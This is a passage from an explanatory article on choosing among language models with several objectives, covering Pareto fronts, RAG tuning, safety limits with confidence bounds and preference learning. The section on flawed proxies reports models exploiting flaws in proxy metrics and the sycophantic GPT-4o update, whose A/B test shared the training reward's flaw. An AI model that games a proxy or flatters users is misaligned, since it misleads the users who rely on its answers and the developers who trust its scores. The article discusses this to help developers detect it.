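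Repeating every test would reduce the noise but could double or triple the cost. Alternating between testing new candidates and retesting those on the front costs less. *InferOpt* selects candidates from the front at the end of its search and retests them on examples the search didn't use.

### Finding a base model to fine-tune

Developers often have dozens of pre-trained models to choose from for a particular task. *Landmark-Guided Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Language Model Selection* (Monteiro, Li and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents LAMPS, an open-source system that searches for the Pareto front over any objectives the developer specifies, such as performance and model size.

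LAMPS fine-tunes candidates on a small part of the task's training data, then on larger and larger parts. The result at each size, called a "landmark", helps predict how well the model will perform after training on all the data. A policy decides which candidate to train further next. The team trained this policy by reinforcement learning on records of earlier fine-tuning runs, so it can learn which early results tend to lead to good final ones.

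A single early score can be misleading. When the team fine-tuned five base models to sort newsgroup posts by topic, the larger models started with higher loss but eventually reached lower loss than the smaller ones. A rule that drops the models with the highest early loss would therefore tend to remove the large ones too soon. Models whose loss fell faster at the start tended to finish with lower loss.

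The team tested LAMPS on 12 text classification datasets that were not in the training records. LAMPS reached 99% of the best possible hypervolume in 73.6% less time on average than fine-tuning every candidate in full, and it was faster than the other practical methods on 9 of the 12 datasets. The table shows the search times for one dataset, Amazon reviews of mobile phones.

| Search method | Cost | Saving |
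|---|---|---|
| Every candidate in full | $5,141.67 | |
| MO-ASHA, a standard multi-fidelity method | $845.20 | 83.5% |
| LAMPS | **$449.58** | **91.2%** |

Most of the saving on this dataset came from stopping weak candidates early, which MO-ASHA also does. LAMPS saved a further $396, but a developer who had to create the training records could spend more than that. One exhaustive search costs $5,142, which would take 13 later searches to recover at this rate. The learned policy is therefore most useful to a team that already has such records or fine-tunes models for many similar tasks.

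A developer in a real search can't tell when they have reached the 99% target, because finding the best hypervolume requires fine-tuning every candidate. A search that reaches the target could also still miss a useful model. In the A, B and C example, a fourth model at (0.55, 0.95) would be on the front but add only 0.0025 to the hypervolume, less than 1% of the total. And all 12 tasks were text classification, where each answer is a label, so the early results might not be as informative for a chat assistant or a model that will later be trained with reinforcement learning.

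*XAutoLM* (Estevanell Valladares, Estevez-Velarde and colleagues, 2025) also uses past runs, but searches over training settings as well as models. It records failures so that later searches can avoid them. It reached a higher best score on five of six tasks than the same search without past runs, and cut the average time per test by a factor of up to 4.5. Simpler ways of reusing runs from other tasks made the results worse.

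### Tuning a complete question-answering system

Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, searched for good configurations of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system splits documents into chunks, finds the chunks most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to write the answer. The search covered seven choices:

- the language model (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B or Llama 3.1 8B)
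- the embedding model, large or small, which represents text as numbers so that the system can find relevant chunks
- the size of the chunks
- how much neighbouring chunks overlap
- how many chunks to retrieve
- how relevant a chunk must be for the system to use it
- the language model's temperature, from 0 to 1.2

The four objectives were cost, latency, safety and alignment. Safety here means how well the retrieved text supports the claims in an answer, and alignment means how helpful and clear the answer is. Both are scored from 0 to 100. The reference point was a cost of $2,000 per million questions, a latency of 20 seconds, and scores of 50 for safety and alignment. A system that retrieves nothing and answers cheaply but badly therefore adds nothing to the hypervolume.

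The team compared two Bayesian methods against two kinds of random sampling. The Bayesian methods were versions of expected hypervolume improvement, one designed for noisy scores and one not. The team ran each method with five random seeds, testing 50 configurations per run. The Bayesian methods chose their first 20 configurations using the more evenly spread kind of random sampling. One task had 50 questions that GPT-4o had written about a 1,000-page accounting guide, and the other had 86 medical questions.

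Both Bayesian methods found clearly better fronts than random sampling on both tasks, and the noisy version did best. The Bayesian methods' advantage appeared after the 20th configuration, when they began to use their surrogates. The table shows the configuration that did best on each objective in the accounting task. Cost is per million questions.

| Best for | Language model | Safety | Alignment | Cost | Latency |
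|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | GPT-4o mini | **98.1** | 61.3 | $585 | 12.4 s |
| Alignment | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8 | **62.0** | $410 | 11.7 s |
| Cost | Llama 3.2 3B | 81.6 | 56.8 | **$91** | 12.8 s |
| Latency | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1 | 54.8 | $145 | **7.3 s** |

The cheapest of these four configurations costs 84% less than the safest, but its safety score is 16.5 points lower. The four therefore don't support Barker and colleagues' claim that large reductions in cost and latency are possible with minimal loss of safety and alignment. If the score is roughly the percentage of claims that the source supports, unsupported claims rise from about 2% to 18%. For an accounting assistant, that increase could easily outweigh a saving of $494 per million questions. The front is useful because it shows this trade-off.

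The test scores are probably too optimistic because the team scored every configuration on the test questions and took the Pareto front from those results. Feurer and colleagues warn against this because it removes configurations that looked good during the search but did badly on the test questions, and a developer might have picked one of those. All the methods benefited from this, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores themselves. Small differences, such as the 0.7 points between the two highest alignment scores, could be noise because there were so few questions.

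The measured latency includes the time to evaluate each answer, which can exceed the time to generate it. A company that doesn't check every answer as it arrives would get different latencies and perhaps a different front. The safety and alignment scores came from software made by Trustwise AI, where four of the six authors worked, and these scores didn't cover toxic answers or leaks of private data. The search kept the prompt fixed. No configuration was best for both tasks, so a developer would have to repeat the search for a new application.

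### Several flawed proxies

Using several objectives doesn't make the individual measurements better. A candidate that exploits a flaw in one proxy can get the best score on it, and no candidate with a worse score there can dominate it. It therefore stays on the Pareto front however bad its other scores are. NSGA-II would even give it priority because it is at one of the front's extremes.

Adding proxies also adds flaws that a search can exploit. In the earlier example with one flawed proxy, a search of 1,000 candidates had a 63% chance of including one that exploits the flaw. With four proxies, each with its own independent flaw of the same kind, the chance of including at least one such candidate rises to 98%. The damage can be smaller than in a search on one score, because the front also contains candidates that don't exploit any flaw. A developer should inspect the extreme candidates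 first, especially any that lead by a wide margin on one measure and do poorly on the rest.

This check fails when the proxies share a flaw. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same flaw as the training reward, so treating the two as separate objectives would not have revealed the sycophancy. Two measurements provide a better check on each other if they can go wrong for different reasons. For example, a model that flatters people would probably score well on user ratings but poorly on a test in which the user is wrong.

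### Searching across all the stages

In principle, a developer could search over pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and compression together, and judge every combination by the final model. But even five options at each of these four stages would give 625 possible final models.

*Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) considers only two stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but concludes that having to run both for every configuration rules out even a moderately broad search. It instead trains a model on past runs to rank configurations for a new dataset, then spends the available computation on the most promising ones. The ranking has to take the dataset into account because the order of the configurations changes from one dataset to another. Yano and colleagues left complex combinations of learning rate schedules across several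 post-training stages to future work.

A joint search makes more sense when two stages take little compute and are closely connected. *AutoQRA* (2026) searches jointly over the number of bits for each layer's weights and the size of the weights that LoRA adds and trains there. Combinations that used the same amount of memory had very different accuracy, and perplexity before fine-tuning did not predict which would be best. Choosing the number of bits first by perplexity could therefore have led to a poor final model.

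A developer can keep several models after each stage of the sequence instead of one. The next table assumes that one pre-training run takes 100 units of computation, one reinforcement learning run 10, one fine-tuning run 2, and compressing and testing a model 1. It also assumes that the developer tries five options at the next stage for each model kept. For the last column, the model leading to the best final result is assumed to have a 60% chance of ranking first at each of the three selections, an 80% chance of ranking in the top two and a 90% chance of ranking in the top three, independently of the other selections.

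| Survivors after each stage | Pre-training runs | Fine-tuning runs | Reinforcement learning runs | Compressed models | Total computation | Chance of keeping the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 565 | 22% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 630 | 51% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 695 | 73% |
| All | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 2,425 | 100% |

Keeping two survivors instead of one uses 12% more computation and more than doubles the chance of finding the best model. The extra computation is small because all the plans share the same five pre-training runs. A search that repeated every stage for each of the 625 combinations would need 70,625 units.

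The models kept after screening should differ from each other. If the two models with the lowest pre-training loss have nearly the same settings, they are likely to fail later for the same reason. Screening by loss alone would have removed the model that ended up best in Yano and colleagues' mid-training experiment. A Pareto front based on loss and the score after a short fine-tuning trial would have kept that model if the trial had ranked it first. For models that will go on to reinforcement learning, accuracy and pass@k after fine-tuning can serve as the two objectives.

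## Deciding on one model: a worked selection

A search over several objectives produces a set of candidates, but a developer usually ships only one. This invented example has six candidates. The loss column shows each base model's pre-training loss. The other columns come from testing the version users would get, using 1,000 questions for accuracy and 1,000 prompts for unsafe answers.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy | Unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts | Cost per 1,000 requests |
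|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2.60** | 71% | 40 | $3.00 |
| B | 2.62 | 76% | 15 | $3.20 |
| C | 2.66 | **78%** | 60 | $3.10 |
| D | 2.71 | 74% | **12** | $1.40 |
| E | 2.75 | 70% | 18 | **$0.90** |
| F | 2.64 | 73% | 25 | $3.60 |

Choosing by loss alone would select A, by accuracy alone C, and by cost alone E. D beats both A and F on all three final measures, which leaves B, C, D and E on the Pareto front. Loss should no longer count as an objective, because it was only a stand-in for final results that the developer now has. Including it would put A back on the front for an advantage that no user would notice.

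Loss would also have been a poor screen. It puts 8 of the 15 model pairs in the same order as accuracy, hardly better than chance. Keeping the three models with the lowest loss would have left A, B and F, eliminating D before the final tests.

### Limits and trade-offs

Next, the developer has to decide which measures to trade against each other and which to treat as limits. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) calls the first optimizing metrics and the second satisficing metrics, which only have to be good enough.

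A developer who knows what a correct answer is worth can easily trade accuracy against cost. A limit is better suited to unsafe answers, because they can harm people who gain nothing from the extra accuracy. A limit of 20 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts, or 2%, leaves models B, D and E.

B gives 20 more correct answers per 1,000 requests than D and costs $1.80 more, so each extra correct answer costs 9 cents. D gives 40 more than E and costs 50 cents more, so each extra correct answer costs 1.25 cents. E is the best choice if a correct answer is worth less than 1.25 cents, D if it is worth between 1.25 and 9 cents, and B if it is worth more than 9 cents.

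C is cheaper and more accurate than B, so the only reason to prefer B is that it gives a quarter as many unsafe answers. A weighted sum could account for this by assigning a cost to each unsafe answer. If a correct answer is worth 15 cents, the sum is highest for C when that cost is below about 7 cents, for B when it is 7 to 40 cents, and for D above that. Few companies would openly value avoiding an unsafe answer at 5 cents, but they could do so without noticing when they choose the weights.

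A limit excludes near misses and also ignores differences among the models that pass. Under a 2% limit, a model with 19 unsafe answers counts as no worse than a model with one. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the limit and also assigning a dollar cost to each unsafe answer from the models that pass. At $1 per unsafe answer, D beats B even when a correct answer is worth 15 cents.

### Who sets the limits

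The people responsible for preventing harm should set the ceiling before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team that favours a particular model can argue for a ceiling that model meets. AI Singapore's *What are some internal and external considerations when selecting evaluation metrics?* recommends agreeing on acceptable thresholds with stakeholders and then optimising the main metric within them. Tornede and colleagues note that automated search can help train fairer models, but that people have to supply values such as fairness.

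Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. It later decided to let behaviour problems block a release, so such measures became limits that a model must stay within to launch.

Choosing a model usually requires more than one limit. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* warns that optimising or constraining one definition of fairness can violate others. Similarly, a limit on unsafe answers needs to be paired with one on unnecessary refusals, though the refusal limit is left out here to keep the example small.

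### How sure the developer is that a limit holds

B's measured rate of 1.5% doesn't prove that its true rate is below 2%, since it may have been lucky with these prompts. A stricter rule requires the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound to be below 2%. For k unsafe answers to n prompts, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound is the rate p that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

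If a model's true unsafe rate were as high as its upper bound, a test would produce k or fewer unsafe answers only 5% of the time. The bound is about 1.9% for D, 2.3% for B and 2.7% for E, so only D passes. D would have failed with one more unsafe answer, its thirteenth, which would have raised its bound to 2.1%.

Many developers instead calculate error bars from a normal approximation, which can fail badly on small tests. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 prompts, the approximation puts its upper bound at zero, while the exact bound is 3%. Under the exact bound, even a model that gives no unsafe answers needs at least 149 prompts to pass a 2% ceiling. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in simulations with 100 questions, and less often on smaller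 tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, and consider the exact bound somewhat too cautious. In simulations with 15 to 100 yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with about 83% for the bootstrap, which resamples the data. For D, the Wilson bound is also 1.9%, so the decision doesn't depend on the method.

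The test also needs enough prompts that a good model will probably pass. A model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 1.2% would pass a 1,000-prompt test only about 58% of the time, because 13 or more unsafe answers would make it fail. With 2,400 prompts, it would pass more than 90% of the time. B would also pass the larger test if its rate stayed at exactly 1.5%. E, at 1.8%, would need more than 12,000 prompts to pass.

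These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and the judge is accurate. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests each reworded ten times, they contain less information than 1,000 separate requests, and the true bound is higher. If the judge misses one unsafe answer in five, D probably gave about 15 unsafe answers rather than the 12 recorded, which means it fails.

### Testing several candidates against the same limit

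The 5% risk of error applies to one test of one model. If the developer tests B, D and E and ships whichever passes, each has its own chance of passing by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the three tests. D's bound then rises to about 2.2%, and no model passes.

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, avoid most of this penalty by splitting the data. They use one part to find the Pareto front and rank its models by how likely they are to meet the limits. They then use the other part to test the models in that order, each at the full risk level the developer accepts (here 5%), and stop at the first failure. If D ranks first, it passes and is approved, and testing stops when B fails. If B ranks first, testing stops with no approved model, even though D would have passed.

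The team tried this on thousands of ways to speed up a small language model while limiting its loss of accuracy. They allowed the chosen settings to break that limit at most 10% of the time. Settings chosen by checking only measured averages broke it more often than that, while the team's own method stayed within the 10%.

An average can also hide rare but severe failures. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) compared 24 configurations, each combining a model, a system prompt and sampling settings. Three language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and disagreement among them lowered the score. The configuration with the best average scored 82.4, but a tenth of its answers fell below 49.6, which ranked it 18th by 10th percentile. The configuration that the paper's method usually chose had a lower average, 78.6, but a higher 10th percentile, 65.1.

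StepCOPS uses 4,000 prompts to propose a minimum level for each configuration's 10th percentile and 2,500 new prompts to test the proposals. It uses Holm's correction, which applies the strictest test to the strongest result and relaxes the standard after each pass. With this method, it confirmed an average of 10.8 proposals, compared with 7.4 with Bonferroni's correction. Holm's correction would not help in the six-model example, because D would have to pass the strictest test before the standard could relax.

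Over 500 repetitions, the minimum level for the selected configuration was valid 96.4% of the time, and the method declined to choose 2.4% of the time. Shihab and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers the judges' scores, not real safety. Declining to choose is useful because even the best available model may not be good enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes the same approach to setting the threshold at which a model should withhold an answer, and returns no threshold if none meets the required error rate.

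### The two-point lead in accuracy

B answered 76% of 1,000 questions correctly and D answered 74%. If the results are independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of about -1.8 to 5.8 points. If the developer had no earlier reason to favour either model, the Bayesian calculation that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives B about an 85% chance of being more accurate.

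Comparing the models' answers question by question could settle whether B's lead is real without new data. If exactly one model was right on only 60 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.8 points, and the lead is probably real. If this happened on 200 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points and the lead remains uncertain. Without this pairing, the developer would need about 3,700 questions for a two-point lead to equal two standard errors.

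B's uncertain two-point lead still has some value, because it is a reasonable estimate of the difference if neither model was picked for its score on these questions. But B costs more than twice as much as D, so a developer who wants evidence before paying more should choose D.

### How the choice changes

The table shows the best model under different rules, assuming the measured accuracies and costs are correct. The last three columns use different values for each additional correct answer.

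| Rule for unsafe answers | Models left | Worth 1 cent | Worth 5 cents | Worth 15 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | All six | E | C | C |
| Measured rate at most 2% | B, D, E | E | D | B |
| Upper bound at most 2.5% | B, D | D | D | B |
| Upper bound at most 2% | D | D | D | D |
| Measured rate at most 1% | None | None | None | None |

D is a good choice if the developer is unsure what a correct answer is worth. Under any limit that D meets, choosing it instead of the best model costs at most $1.20 per 1,000 requests. Without a limit, the loss can reach $4.30, because C gives more correct answers and its unsafe answers aren't penalized. The strictest rule leaves no model to choose, so the developer would have to keep the current model or train new candidates.

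### Priorities instead of weights

A developer who can't assign a monetary value to accuracy may still be able to rank the objectives. In lexicographic optimisation, as *ParetoChat* (2026) defines it, any improvement in a higher-priority objective outweighs every possible improvement in those below it. With safety first, this method selects D over B because D gave three fewer unsafe answers in 1,000, a difference well within the noise. Accuracy and cost would matter only if two models tied exactly on safety.

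Tolerances make the rule more reasonable. Let J_i be a model's score on the objective with priority i, with higher better, and let ε_i be the tolerance for that objective. Adapted from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each step keeps the models

$$X_{i+1} = \{x \in X_i : \max_{x' \in X_i} J_i(x') - J_i(x) \le \varepsilon_i\}$$

With a tolerance of five unsafe answers, B and D remain. If the tolerance for accuracy is one point, B is chosen. If it is two points, both remain and D is chosen because it costs less. The tolerances therefore affect the choice as much as weights would, and the developer has to justify them as carefully. *HyperTime* (2023) describes a hyperparameter search, LexiFlow, that compares candidates in this way and accepts optional tolerances.

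*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) reports that people usually find it easier to rank objectives than to give them numerical weights. But only two of the study's four objectives had a natural order, so it tested two rankings. In the six-model example, safety can reasonably come first, but accuracy and cost have no obvious order. Setting a limit on unsafe answers and then deciding how much to pay for accuracy fits this case better than a full ranking.

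### Learning preferences from comparisons

People can also reveal their price for a correct answer by choosing between examples. If a manager prefers D to E on accuracy and cost, they must value a correct answer at more than 1.25 cents. If they also prefer D to B, they must value it at less than 9 cents. The developer could narrow the range further with an invented pair, such as by asking whether 25 more correct answers would justify an extra $1, which tests a price of 4 cents.

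Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, apply this idea to whole Pareto fronts. Their system trains a few configurations, each of which produces a front of models with different accuracy and energy use. It shows the user pairs of fronts and asks which is better. If f_P is a list of numbers describing front P, the system looks for weights w such that

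$$w^{\top}(f_{P_1} - f_{P_2}) > 0$$

whenever the user preferred P₁ to P₂. The weighted sum then serves as the score for an ordinary hyperparameter search.

The team simulated users who judged fronts by one of four standard measures, and used 28 comparisons, one for each pair of eight fronts. The learned score matched or beat searching directly on one of these measures in 11 of 16 cases. It helped most when the user had set the search to optimise the wrong measure. For users who wanted fronts that covered a wide range, the learned score gave a spread of 0.61, compared with 0.65 from searching for spread directly and 0.19 from mistakenly searching for evenly spaced models.

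Simulated users apply their rule consistently, but real users may get tired or change their minds. Giovanelli and colleagues also say that the method is limited in practice to two objectives, because people find it hard to compare fronts with more than two. The experiments used small neural networks rather than language models. Someone choosing among four finished models can compare them directly, so the method is more useful earlier, for choosing which fronts to explore during a search.

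*An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) found that asking users to compare random pairs revealed the least about their preferences, while asking them to compare carefully chosen whole fronts revealed the most. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) assumes that a user will never prefer an option to one that dominates it, so the system doesn't need to ask about such pairs. Because one person may weigh the objectives in more than one way, *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) models a single decision-maker's preferences as a mixture of several types and looks for the options that do best on average across them. When several people decide, averaging their preferences could hide a disagreement that they should settle themselves.

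A learned preference is also easier to challenge if people can read it. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) represents preferences as a decision tree. In one example, three comparisons produced a tree showing a preference for values between 0.3 and 0.6 on one objective. A manager who disagrees with that range can correct it.

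### The case for a single score

Ng advises teams to agree on a single number to optimise, and AI Singapore says a team that has agreed on its metric will progress faster. With one number to compare, anyone can see at once whether a new model is better, and an automated search can rank thousands of candidates without human input. A single score also makes it harder for a manager to pick a favourite and justify it afterwards.

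AI Singapore gives accuracy minus half the runtime as an example of a single score. If we replace runtime with cost in dollars, this formula selects C, the model with the most unsafe answers. Even if we added a term for unsafe answers, enough extra accuracy could still offset any number of them.

A rule such as "the highest value among models that meet every limit" is as quick to apply and as easy to check as a formula that combines every measure. It also shows why a model lost, whereas a low combined score doesn't show whether the model was unsafe or merely expensive. Ng and AI Singapore both allow for limits alongside the main metric.

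### A staged selection procedure

A developer starting with many candidates can combine these rules with the earlier tests:

1. Write down the limits, the required confidence, the value of a correct answer, and what happens if no model passes. Do this before seeing any results.
2. Set aside three collections of test examples, one to guide the search, one to nominate a finalist and one as the holdout set. Make the holdout set large enough that a good model will probably pass.
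3. Screen out failed training runs and models that can't meet the memory or latency limits. Use loss only among candidates with similar training settings, and short fine-tuning trials for the rest.
4. Keep at least two survivors after each stage, and make sure they differ in more than their random seed. Keep more where the proxy is weak.
5. Put each survivor into the form that users will get, including its compression, system prompt and sampling settings. Then freeze it and repeat the accuracy, behaviour and cost tests.
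6. On the nomination data, drop the models that miss a limit or are dominated. Nominate the one with the highest value.
7. Test the nominee on the holdout set once. If it fails, keep the current model or collect a new holdout set. Trying the runner-up on the same examples gives the developer a second chance to pass by luck.
8. Record every rejected candidate, with its settings, its scores at each stage and the reason for dropping it.

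The record makes it possible to revisit the decision when conditions change. If B's cost fell from $3.20 to $1.60, for example, each extra correct answer would cost 1 cent instead of 9, and a larger safety test of B could be worthwhile. The record also shows how many candidates the search tried, which helps estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck.

The developer can use the same records to test the next proxy on past candidates, but only if some of the rejected models have final scores. Without those scores, the developer can't tell how many good models the current proxy removed. Training a few randomly chosen rejects to the end would provide them.
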